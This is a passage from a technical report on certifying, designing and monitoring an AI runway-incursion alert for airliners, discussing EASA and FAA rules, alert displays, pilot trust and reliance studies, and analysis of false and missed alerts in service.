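| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention |

The runway function would probably be Level 1, because it warns the pilots and leaves the go-around to them. If it could start the go-around itself, it would be at least Level 2. EASA already has this kind of product in mind. A presentation by Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* listed runway incursion detection by computer vision among the uses of AI in aviation.

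EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments on 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Suppliers can therefore use the specifications as a guide to what EASA may require, but can't yet treat them as final rules.

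EASA's September summary indicates what evidence of performance the agency wants. Suppliers should show that the system works safely and reliably within its declared domain, and that they controlled how they collected, selected and labelled the data. Tests should cover abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system.

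On human factors, EASA asks whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how designers have handled alerts, training and manual override. It recognises that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Once a system is approved, EASA expects operators or manufacturers to have ways of detecting falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

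The summary sets no numerical limit on false or missed alerts. A supplier could follow EASA's approach and still have to agree with the regulator on an acceptable rate, much as under the American rule on cockpit alerts.

EASA has also been extending its guidance, known as the concept paper. Issue 2 (EASA, 2024), published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. A proposed Issue 3 (EASA, 2026), released in June 2026 with comments due by 12 August, adds Level 3 and other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. These additions matter more for aircraft that might fly with nobody on board than for a camera that warns two pilots.

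### The FAA's position

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general guidance. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency expects existing rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, although manufacturers will need new ways to show that they comply. Until those exist, the FAA and each applicant agree on criteria in documents called issue papers. The agency wants companies to start with uses where errors do little harm, so that both it and the applicants can gain experience before anyone proposes a more critical use.

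This gives a supplier some flexibility but little certainty. Two companies with similar runway functions could negotiate different evidence requirements, at least until the FAA turns its experience into general policy. EASA states more of its expectations early, but it risks writing them before anyone has much experience approving such systems.

The FAA treats problems between pilots and automation as ordinary human factors issues unless AI introduces a new risk. In its roadmap, the FAA deliberately avoids discussing trust in AI or calling a system a copilot, because human-sounding language can blur who is responsible. Existing rules on false and nuisance alerts still apply to the runway function. But a trained network's errors are harder for pilots to anticipate, which seems a good reason to test specifically for that difficulty.

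Once in service, a learned system would come under the FAA's existing programme for monitoring aircraft safety. Manufacturers could use flight data to find faults and train a better version, but would have to assure the new version before installing it. The roadmap gives lower priority to systems that keep learning in flight, because nobody can approve each version in advance.

The roadmap scheduled two draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for an advisory circular. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but this does not show whether the agency had completed or postponed the earlier ones. Industry committees are also writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025)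 were aiming to publish it in June 2026.

A company developing the runway function now should therefore discuss its test plan with the regulator before collecting the data. If it records 12,000 approaches and the regulator then asks for separate results for each airport or for low sun, the company may have to redo much of the work.

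## Designing the display, the procedure and the training

Even after thorough testing of the runway function, an airline must decide what its pilots should do when the voice alert sounds at 300 feet. If pilots are to judge each alert, they need a way to do so within seconds. If the procedure requires an immediate go-around every time, someone must first show that this is safer than checking the alert before acting. The display and the training must match the procedure, since a spoken "go around" command makes little sense if the manual requires pilots to check first.

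### When pilots should obey at once

International rules require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

The main reason is that when two aircraft both carry TCAS, their units exchange messages so that one commands a climb and the other a descent. Neither crew can see the other's command, so a pilot who overrides TCAS may fly into the space the other aircraft is about to enter. This happened over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002. TCAS commanded a Russian airliner to climb and a cargo aircraft to descend. The controller, who did not know about either command, told the airliner to descend, and its crew followed his instruction. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

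The rule makes sense even though many advisories turn out to be unnecessary, because a needless level-off usually does little harm. But radar data suggest that crews respond as required to only about half of advisories.

Whether crews should obey the runway function depends mainly on how well they can check an alert and how much harm a needless go-around does. Coordination is not a reason to obey it, because a van on the runway is not following a matching command. The next table compares two procedures over a million approaches, ten of them to an occupied runway. It uses the function's assumed error rates and assumes that pilots who look first spot 95% of obstructions in clear air and 30% in haze, and never mistakenly see one on an empty runway.

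| Per million approaches | Go around at every alert | Look first, in clear air | Look first, in haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied runways on which the function alerts and the crew go around | 9.9 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| Needless go-arounds | About 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In clear air, obeying every alert causes about 2,000 needless go-arounds for each extra landing on an occupied runway that it prevents, compared with about 145 in haze. If such a landing is 10,000 times as bad as a needless go-around, crews should obey every alert in both conditions. If it is only 1,000 times as bad, they should obey in haze but look first in clear air.

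One instruction could cover both conditions: go around unless you can see that the whole runway is clear. It asks pilots to confirm that the runway is clear because, in haze, not seeing a van is weak evidence that none is there. The procedure would also need a height below which pilots stop checking, since the aircraft descends about 12 feet each second. Like the TCAS rule, it would need exceptions, such as for an aircraft without enough fuel for another approach.

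### Naming the danger or commanding the response

The runway function could announce "runway occupied", which describes the situation, or "go around", which tells the pilots what to do. Designers call the first a status display and the second a command display.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and colleagues compared status and command displays in a simulator. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches in which they encountered icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the aid was right, but pilots did worse than those with no aid when it was wrong. Their performance suffered most with command displays and unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and colleagues concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work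 unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

This advice may not apply fully to the runway function, because a needless go-around is usually safe. With icing, a pilot who obeys a wrong command may make the problem worse, since ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite recovery from ice on the wing. It therefore seems reasonable for the runway alert to give both the danger and the response, as in "runway occupied, go around". The pilots then know at once what to do, and what to look for if the procedure allows them to check.

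### Showing how likely the danger is

Likelihood alarms are graded alerts whose levels show how probable the danger is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 with only four people, who tracked a target while monitoring a display of four numbers. An automated monitor used colours or synthetic speech to show how likely the numbers were to contain a signal. The alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily demand more of it.

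Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Half had an ordinary red alarm. The other half got the same number of alerts, but most were amber and meant only that a fault was possible. Their red alerts appeared 16 times in 100 trials and were right 14 times. Within each group, half the participants could check an alert against the raw data.

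People with the two-level system trusted it more, complied more with its alarms and did better at both of their tasks. Being able to check the alarms helped everyone with the alarm task, but with the ordinary alarm, checking took so much effort that people did worse at their other task. The two-level system avoided this problem, which matters for pilots who have to fly the aircraft while checking an alert.

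Splitting the runway function's existing alerts in the same way would work less well, because occupied runways are rare. If the designers added a second threshold at the earlier bell-curve setting that gives a false positive rate of 0.01%, a pilot would get about 14 false cautions over a career. Only about 1 caution in 2,600 and 1 warning in 11 would be right. To make 88% of warnings right, as in the experiment, the designers would have to set the second threshold so high that about a quarter of occupied runways would produce only a caution. Pilots who had learned to dismiss cautions might land on those runways.

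Likelihood alerts have not helped in every experiment. In four dissertation experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that they did not offset the disadvantages of a lower alert threshold. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the alert levels in the related study by Wickens and Colcombe conveyed likelihood, because those levels reflected the distance between aircraft. A pilot could similarly confuse likelihood with urgency, and read an amber runway alert as "not urgent yet" when it means "probably false".

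### Confidence that changes during the flight

A system can also show pilots how much to trust it before it gives any alert. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw the aid's continually updated confidence in its own performance.

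Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The stall results are better evidence than a trust rating, though the pilots got far more practice in a short time than they would from runway alerts in service.

For the runway function, the most useful information for the crew is probably which conditions are degrading the camera. A message such as "runway camera degraded, low sun" could appear before the approach begins, while the crew have time to plan a more careful look at the runway. A percentage shown with the alert would be harder to use at 300 feet, even if testers had checked the scores in the same light.

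### What pilots say they want

Pilots in interviews have been reluctant to judge an AI system's reliability during an emergency. For *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022), Storath, Zhang and colleagues showed three experienced pilots two prototypes of a tool for choosing an alternative airport. One placed warnings beside individual facts, such as a poor runway surface, and the other ranked the airports. The pilots wanted a system that was guaranteed to be trustworthy. One said that if he had to worry about missing information or miscalculations, the tool would occupy him "more than taking the decision myself".

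No supplier can guarantee that a detector will never be wrong, and the same pilots said they never trusted anything blindly. Three pilots are too few to represent the profession, and Storath and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The interviews also don't contradict McGuirl and Sarter's results, since people may dislike a display that helps them. Still, the complaint is sensible, because a busy crew has no reason to use an aid if checking it takes longer than doing without it.

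Storath and colleagues suggest supporting pilots earlier in the flight instead. Airline pilots already keep track of nearby airports in case something goes wrong. One of the three pilots had made only four or five diversions in twelve years, and doubted that pilots would accept a tool they saw only during diversions. Pilots who used the tool on every flight could learn its limits when little depended on it.

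*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 32 professional pilots in a simulator. Eight had a table of airports with no AI support. Another eight got ranked recommendations once an emergency began. A third group saw coloured highlights marking possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, but got no recommendations. The last group had highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula, but the pilots would have found its workings about as hard to follow as a trained network's.

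In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the system favoured Hanover. It did not account for the many other aircraft that would also divert there and fill the airport. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Support | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights only | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

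Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group without AI, and that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The differences among the three AI groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives some evidence that recommendations can stop pilots from thinking of what a system has left out, but it doesn't show that highlights prevent this.

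The highlights also marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good airport to choose. Many pilots considered the wet runway harmless but found the red hard to ignore. One said that it made him look at Hanover, so an unnecessary caution pushed him towards a worse option. Pilots without the highlights mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all.

Early support seemed most useful when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots who had used the highlights beforehand often already had an airport in mind, and a recommendation could confirm it. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who had only recommendations, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. In another scenario, an engine failure kept pilots busy for several minutes while the aircraft flew on, which made their earlier planning less useful.

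The runway function could support the crew in a similar way. Well before the alert height, a small display could show any traffic detected on or near the runway and whether the camera had a good view. Designers would have to test whether the display distracted pilots from flying or led them to stop looking outside.

### Explanations that raise trust and explanations that expose errors

Pilots often ask for explanations. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports interviews with four experienced pilots, who particularly wanted reasons when a system's advice differed from their own view. In the later experiment, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system had taken into account, such as whether the flying time to an airport included the approach. Only a few asked how the AI worked.

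In *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) describes a study at the German Aerospace Center of how explanations affect trust. Eighteen pilots used an advisory system on two flights in a simulated Airbus A320-family cockpit. The system warned them of events such as strong crosswinds or a closed runway. Nine of the pilots could also open pages that gave the source of each message, a confidence scale and details of the airports.

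Four trust questionnaires produced only one significant difference between pilots with and without explanations. After the second flight, those with explanations agreed more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system adequately, scoring 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.7. When pilots were asked directly how much they trusted the system, the two groups' average ratings were the same on each flight. With so many questions, a single difference could be due to chance. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a real effect. In interviews, pilots said explanations helped them trust the system, and they especially valued seeing where the data came from. They were unsure what to do with the confidence scale, and several said they would need experience to interpret it.

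Ternus wrote the messages by hand with help from experts and made none of them deliberately wrong. The study could therefore measure whether explanations increased pilots' trust, but not whether they helped pilots reject bad advice. An explanation that increases trust in every alert also increases trust in false ones. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies often found this effect, even among experts.

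To find out how an explanation affects pilots' responses, testers have to give pilots both correct and false alerts and count how many of each the pilots act on. All the figures in the next table are invented.

| Display | Pilots who act on correct alerts | Pilots who act on false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 80% | 60% |
| Alert with a reassuring explanation | 90% | 85% |
| Alert with an explanation that exposes errors | 88% | 30% |

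The reassuring explanation might get the highest trust ratings, but it makes pilots worse at telling correct alerts from false ones. For the runway function, "aircraft detected, high confidence" would probably reassure pilots. A camera image with the suspected aircraft outlined could help a pilot spot an error, such as a hangar's shadow mistaken for an aircraft. But she would have to look down at a screen, which is a poor use of the last seconds before landing.

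The image might be more useful after the flight. A crew who went around in haze could see what set off the alert and find out whether the runway was occupied.

### Training for errors

Pilots need to know how often the function is wrong, in terms they can use. "99.9% accurate" would mislead them. On the assumed figures, an instructor could say, "You can expect a false alert every two or three years. Only about one alert in a hundred is right, but we go around every time because going around for a false alert takes only a few minutes." The instructor needs to include the reason for going around, since a pilot who heard only the figures might conclude that alerts are not worth obeying. An airline should test the wording on pilots before using it, because even the full explanation might reduce compliance.

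The instructor should also explain what the absence of an alert means. One pilot interviewed by Zhang, Liu and Hußmann described monitoring the instruments as "only psychological", because a warning would appear if any value were abnormal. Relying on the runway function in this way would be unsafe whenever it was off or its view was poor.

Simulator sessions can give pilots experience that ordinary flying does not. At the assumed rates, only about one pilot in 600 would ever meet an occupied runway that the function missed, so training should include an approach where a vehicle is visible on the runway and no alert sounds. It should also include correct alerts, as well as false alerts in clear air and in haze. Afterwards, the instructor should tell the crew which alerts were correct and remind them that the mix in service is very different.

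Before their main test, Wiczorek and Manzey's participants completed 60 practice trials in which they heard a sound whenever they made a wrong decision. An airline could hardly give that much simulator time to one alert. The less practice pilots get, the stronger the case for a simple procedure that does not require them to estimate the alert's reliability.

Pritchett (2001), in *Reviewing The Role of Cockpit Alerting Systems*, discusses training pilots to accept false alarms, and notes that pilots often receive conflicting messages about how to use alerting systems. This could happen with the runway function. The manual might require a go-around at every alert, while an instructor praises a pilot for spotting that one was false and continuing to land. A manager might ask another pilot to justify the fuel used on a needless go-around. Legal worries, however, could give pilots a reason to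 follow advice they doubt. One pilot interviewed by Storath and colleagues thought that a screenshot from a certified tool would help him defend a decision in court.

If the procedure tells pilots to obey the alert, instructors and managers should treat a go-around after a false alert as correct. If it tells pilots to judge whether the alert is real, instructors and managers should assess whether the pilot checked properly, even when the decision turned out badly. The manual should also state who makes the check. The pilot flying could prepare to go around while the other pilot looks along the runway, so that the check delays the go-around less.

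### Matching the alert to the situation

The next table combines the evidence on displays with the earlier arithmetic as a starting point for design. Its boundaries are matters of judgement, because no experiment has established them.

| Time to act | Ease of checking | Share of alerts that are right | Form of alert | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, with another aircraft following a matching command | Unreliable, because the crew cannot see the other command | Can be low if needless manoeuvres do little harm | Spoken and displayed command | Obey at once unless this would endanger the aircraft |
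| Seconds | Hard, such as a runway in haze | Low, but the response is usually safe | Warning that gives the danger and the response | Respond to every alert |
| Seconds | Easy, such as a runway in clear air | Low, but the response is usually safe | Warning that gives the danger and the response | Respond unless the crew can see that there is no danger; below a set height, always respond |
| Seconds | Hard | Low, and the response is itself dangerous | No alert until the detector improves, except in conditions where it performs well | Tell the crew when the function is off, and have them use other precautions |
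| Half a minute or more | Easy | Low | Caution that says where to look | Check, then decide by a stated height or time |
| Several minutes | Possible, but takes effort | Varies with conditions | Status display with the source and age of the data and, if tested, a likelihood level | Form a plan first, then compare it with the system's advice |
| Several minutes | Easy | High | Caution or advisory with a checklist | Confirm the problem, then follow the checklist |

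## Testing with pilots and monitoring in service

A simulator trial can show whether pilots respond to the runway function as the airline's procedure requires. It can't reproduce the years that pass between alerts in service, so the airline also has to keep counting errors and checking crews' responses after it installs the function.

### Designing a trial

If every flight in a trial contains a danger, pilots learn to expect one and have good reason to believe any alert. This happened in Pritchett and Hansman's simulator, where the other aircraft strayed on every approach. A sound trial mixes correct, false and missed alerts with many uneventful flights. Some pilots should also fly the same approaches without the alerting function, because a pilot who goes around after an alert about a van on the runway might have seen the van without it.

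In one possible design, 120 airline pilots each fly 40 approaches over several sessions. Thirty of them fly without the runway function. The other 90 form three groups of 30, which get zero, two or six false alerts before any vehicle appears. Every pilot then encounters a vehicle in haze on two separate approaches. Pilots with the function get an alert for only one of the two vehicles, and for half of these pilots the missed alert comes first. The other approaches are uneventful.

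This trial is fairly large, but it still has limitations. Pilots will be on guard for the second vehicle after seeing the first, so only 15 pilots in each group with the function get the correct alert as a complete surprise. With so few pilots, the trial has only about an even chance of detecting a drop in compliance from 90% to 60%. In the group with the most false alerts, 1 alert in 7 is correct, compared with about 1 in 27 in service if the function just meets its targets. The trial can show whether compliance falls as false alerts build up, but the researchers would have to extrapolate the results to airline flying.

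They should record four things separately:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Share of alerts after which the crew go around, with correct and false alerts counted separately | A crew who look, see a clear runway and land have not complied, but have done no harm |
| Reliance | Time spent looking at the runway when there is no alert, and share of missed vehicles that crews spot, compared with crews who have no function | Each pilot meets only one missed vehicle |
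| Response time | Seconds from the alert to the first go-around action | An average leaves out pilots who never respond |
| Stated trust | A rating after each session | Pilots may be polite, or may be rating something else |

Researchers can't always borrow measures of reliance from other fields. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures reliance as the share of bags a screener passes when the aid reports no target. If the same measure were applied to landing on a runway that is nearly always clear, a pilot who checks carefully and a pilot who never looks would both score close to 100%, because both would land almost every time. Eye tracking can distinguish the two. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a European simulator trial that used eye tracking, along with records of the pilots' decisions and their comments on trust.

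The comparison group shows whether the function helps at all. Let *s* be its sensitivity, *c* the share of correct alerts after which crews go around, and *d* the share of missed vehicles that crews spot for themselves. Crews with the function then go around for this share of occupied runways:

***s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *d***

Suppose that in some kinds of haze *s* is only 50%, *c* is 90% and *d* is 40%, and that crews without the function manage 60%. The total with the function is 65%, which is slightly better. If crews relied on the function so much that *d* fell to 20%, the total would be 55%, and they would be safer without it. A trial that measured only compliance would record 90% in both cases.

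### Why a trust rating cannot replace behaviour

Pilots' reported trust in the function may not show how much they depend on it, although asking about trust would be much cheaper than measuring dependence. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation between the two was quite low. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience as other influences on dependence.

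The link was closer in some experiments. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people received automated advice on avoidance manoeuvres, and their trust ratings correlated with their compliance at 0.59 in one condition and 0.67 in the other. These correlations are strong for a questionnaire, but differences in trust still accounted for only 35% to 45% of the variation in compliance. An airline couldn't tell in advance whether the correlation for its own function would be near 0.6 or near zero, and it would have to measure behaviour to find out.

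People can say they distrust a system and still rely on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI answers, mentioning made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily. These students were not pilots, and no lives depended on their choices.

A trust rating also doesn't measure how a pilot responds to individual alerts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system, and reliance as accepting or rejecting its advice case by case. A pilot who rates the runway function 7 out of 10 might go around for every alert, only for the alerts that warrant it, or for the wrong ones.

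### The LISA study

Few published studies have put pilots in dangerous situations with an AI assistant and counted how many avoided an accident. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues presented one, *A Pilot Study*, at a workshop in March 2025. They built LISA, an assistant that uses written rules and machine learning to compare the state of the aircraft with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It gives short spoken and written alerts without being asked.

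The researchers recruited 23 pilots, most with private licences, and assigned them at random to LISA or to a chat assistant. The chat assistant was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, with access to a library that included the aircraft's manuals, flying videos and airport information. Pilots could type or speak to it, and the researchers encouraged but did not require them to use it. Both groups knew they were evaluating an automated assistant, but not which of the two was the researchers' own.

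Both scenarios recreated real accidents in a home flight simulator with physical controls. The pilots had to fly a fully loaded single-engine Beech G36 out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, at 39°C. Hot, thin air reduces engine power and lift, so the aircraft could barely climb.

In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only visible sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed only if they did not attempt to take off. All of the pilots with the chat assistant took off, lost control and hit the ground, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident.

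The engine worked normally in the second scenario, but the wind favoured a runway that led into a canyon. The pilots also had to take off with the flaps up, whereas most training aircraft take off better with them slightly extended. That instruction was in a 419-page handbook. Pilots had two attempts to reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. All the LISA pilots succeeded, compared with 36% of the others.

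Nine of the eleven comparison pilots did not use the chat assistant in the second scenario, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to frustration and lost trust after the first. The other two asked it about flaps, got advice that suited a typical training aircraft but was wrong for this one, and crashed. The wrong answer confirmed what most pilots already believed, so it removed a doubt that might have prevented the crashes.

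The chat assistant's mistakes explain only a small part of the difference, though. Seven comparison pilots failed the second scenario, and five of them had not consulted the assistant. Of the nine who flew without its help, four (44%) succeeded, still far below the result with LISA.

The sample is small, and its exact size is unclear. Of the 23 pilots, 11 were in the comparison group, which leaves 12 with LISA, but 80% of 12 is not a whole number. Arnold and colleagues left out anyone who declined to fly, so perhaps ten LISA pilots flew and eight passed the first scenario. If so, chance alone would very rarely produce differences as large as these, but LISA's true success rate in that scenario could be between about 44% and 97%. Leaving out the pilots who declined is also a drawback, because staying on the ground was a safe choice and an assistant might influence how many pilots make it.

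The comparison also changed several things at once. LISA gave brief warnings without being asked, while the chat assistant gave long answers and only when asked. A pilot who hasn't noticed that the engine is weak won't ask about it. The result is good evidence that an unprompted warning can help, but it doesn't show that LISA's reasoning from past accidents is better than a simple alert for low engine speed. A harder test would use kinds of accidents that aren't in LISA's library.

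In tests without pilots, Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of error in 2026 language models, although newer models might still do better than one from 2024. They name the error as one of two problems for future work to correct. Their models had no handbook, but the chat assistant in the LISA study could search the aircraft's manuals and still gave the wrong flap setting, so giving a model the right document does not guarantee that it will use it.

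The study's biggest gap on false alerts is that both of its scenarios were dangerous. The pilots also knew the scenarios came from real accidents, so they had good reason to believe a warning. Nobody measured how often LISA would interrupt an ordinary take-off. If 1 take-off in 20 triggered an unnecessary warning, a pilot who made 100 take-offs a year would hear five such warnings, and might be slow to believe a real one about an engine failure. Arnold and colleagues could test this by having pilots fly dozens of normal departures with LISA before one in which the engine fails.

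The ratings in this study also show why researchers need to watch what pilots do. Some comparison pilots gave the chat assistant 3 or 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, then explained that they had hardly used it or hadn't wanted to offend the researchers. One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, blamed it for not preventing the accidents and rated it 1 out of 5. The helpfulness score correlated strongly (0.81) with a standard usability questionnaire, but this only shows that two sets of opinions agreed.

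### Trials in the air

The US Air Force and Stanford University have tested an AI assistant in flight (Beach, 2026, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*). In a Learjet 25, 24 pilots from the Air Force Test Pilot School flew two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The assistant runs on an iPad and searches manuals and checklists when a pilot notices something wrong. The researchers wanted to measure its effect on pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of confusing failures.

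Having each pilot fly both with and without the assistant removes differences in skill between groups. But the same failure can surprise a pilot only once, so researchers need two scenarios of similar difficulty and should have half the pilots use the assistant in each. Test pilots might also question the assistant's answers more than an airline captain would near the end of a night flight, because their job is to look for faults in new equipment.

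In January 2026, the researchers were still analysing the results and planned to describe them in a paper, which does not appear to have been published by early October. So far, the trial shows that such an assistant can be flown and studied safely, but not whether it helps. Because the assistant answers questions, the trial will probably reveal more about wrong advice than about false alerts.

Other flight tests have been smaller. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights with four test pilots near Gorizia in Italy in May 2025, covering both normal flight and simulated emergencies. According to Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026), the start-up Beacon AI flew its assistant, Murdock, on five flights of operational Air Force tankers, for a total of 20 hours. Flying with working crews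 is valuable, but 20 hours is too short to reveal much about rare errors. Even if Murdock gave no false alerts in that time, its true false-alert rate could be as high as one every seven hours.

### What to record in service

Airlines already have a system for this kind of monitoring. After each flight they can download data from the aircraft's recorders and search it for events such as TCAS advisories. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020) explains how to use the data. An analyst checks whether the crew filed a report, then whether they responded within the time limit and at the required vertical speed. The airline also counts advisories per flight and per flight hour, and breaks them down by type, altitude, aircraft and duration.

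For the runway function, the airline would need to record the following on every approach, including those without an alert:

- the software version, the alert threshold and whether the function was on;
- the airport, runway, time, visibility and height of the sun;
- the detector's scores throughout the approach, with camera images from before and after any alert;
- the time and height of any alert, the crew's first action and whether they landed;
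- what was on the runway, with the source of that information, once an analyst has established it.

The uneventful approaches matter because the false positive rate can't be calculated without the number of safe approaches. An airline that kept records of only its 70 alerts could not tell whether the rate had risen or it had flown more.

Flight data can't show why a crew ignored an alert, so the airline also has to ask the pilots. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend going through an animation of the flight with both pilots "in a positive spirit as a learning opportunity". If the crew haven't filed a report, typically only a designated gatekeeper may contact them, which protects their identity. Without this protection, pilots who landed after an alert would have a good reason not to talk about it.

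Talking to crews can reveal problems that a count would miss. An earlier version of TCAS told pilots to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when they needed to climb or descend more slowly. Monitoring found that some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. The fault was in the wording, so changing the alert threshold would not have fixed it. The next version changed the instruction to "level off, level off".

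### Judging afterwards whether an alert was needed

*Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) is a good model for judging large numbers of alerts. The study covers 36,689 TCAS resolution advisories that FAA radars recorded around five large US urban areas in 2008 and 2009. For each advisory, software reconstructed the paths of both aircraft second by second, classified each aircraft as climbing, descending or flying level, and measured the distance between them at their closest point.

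About 66% of the advisories came from encounters in which the aircraft were roughly 500 feet apart vertically, and another 7% from encounters at roughly 1,000 feet. These are standard safe distances. In the United States, 500 feet is the usual vertical gap between an aircraft flying on instruments and one whose pilot is navigating by sight, and 1,000 feet is the gap between two aircraft on instruments. TCAS can issue an advisory whenever it predicts a gap of less than 600 feet, so aircraft correctly flying 500 feet apart will often set it off.

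Under the ICAO definition that Olszta and Olson quote, an advisory is unnecessary if TCAS worked to its specification but there was not, and would not have been, a risk of collision. Nearly three-quarters of the advisories may therefore have been unnecessary, but Olszta and Olson resist that conclusion. When two level aircraft were 500 feet apart, 90% of the advisories were only instructions not to change vertical speed. The designers intended these advisories, because there would be very little time to react if one aircraft suddenly climbed or descended towards the other.

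Both views are reasonable. About 15% of the advisories at these standard distances told pilots to climb or descend, or roughly 11% of all advisories in the study. A regulator worried about disruption should look at the 11%, while one worried about pilots getting used to needless alerts should look at the 73%. The airline could likewise report all false positives from the runway function and, separately, those that led to a go-around.

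The study also shows how monitoring can point to a cause outside the alerting system. Advisories at 1,000 feet clustered near Los Angeles and Dallas at points where climbing and descending routes cross. When an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude quickly, TCAS can project that it will continue past that altitude. IATA and EUROCONTROL advise pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet, which should prevent some of these advisories without making TCAS less sensitive.

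One weakness of this method is that the alert can change the outcome. If a pilot levels off in response to a TCAS advisory, the aircraft may pass 1,000 feet apart, and the recording will look much like a planned level-off that needed no advisory. Likewise, after a go-around, the recording can't show where the van would have been at touchdown. Analysts who don't know what the crew decided should estimate what would have happened without the alert, and record the case as doubtful if they can't tell.

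### Finding missed alerts

Olszta and Olson's records contain only encounters in which TCAS issued an advisory, so they can't show any that it missed. If the runway function failed to alert the crew to a vehicle, a list of its alerts wouldn't show the failure either. The crew might see the vehicle and go around, or land past it without knowing it was there.

Checking a random sample of approaches without alerts would be almost useless. At the assumed base rate, about two in 200,000 approaches are to an occupied runway, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including one.

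The airline has to search where misses are likely. Airport surface radar and vehicles' position signals can show which runways were occupied, independently of the camera. The airline can also check go-arounds without an alert, controllers' incident reports and crews' reports. The manufacturer could rerun the recorded images with a much lower threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would give analysts about 2,000 approaches to review, which is feasible. But if the network can't recognise a van at all, lowering the threshold won't reveal it, so independent records are better evidence.

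Common situations can also provide some evidence about rare ones. On many approaches, an aircraft that has just landed is still on the runway when the next one is a few miles away. It will leave in time, so no alert is necessary, but the recorded scores should show that the camera detected it. If the scores for these aircraft fell over several months, the cause might be a dirty lens or a software change. These scores wouldn't measure how well the function detects a person on foot.

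The airline could measure reliance in the simulator sessions that pilots already attend. Each session could include one vehicle that triggers no alert, and the airline could track whether the share of pilots who spot it changes from year to year.

### When the count is too high

Under the example target of 2.5 false positives per 10,000 safe approaches, 200,000 safe approaches should produce about 50. The actual number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 50) if the errors are independent, so a count of 57 would be unremarkable. The airline should investigate a count of 70, because a function exactly at its target would produce 70 or more in only about one of every 230 sets of 200,000 approaches.

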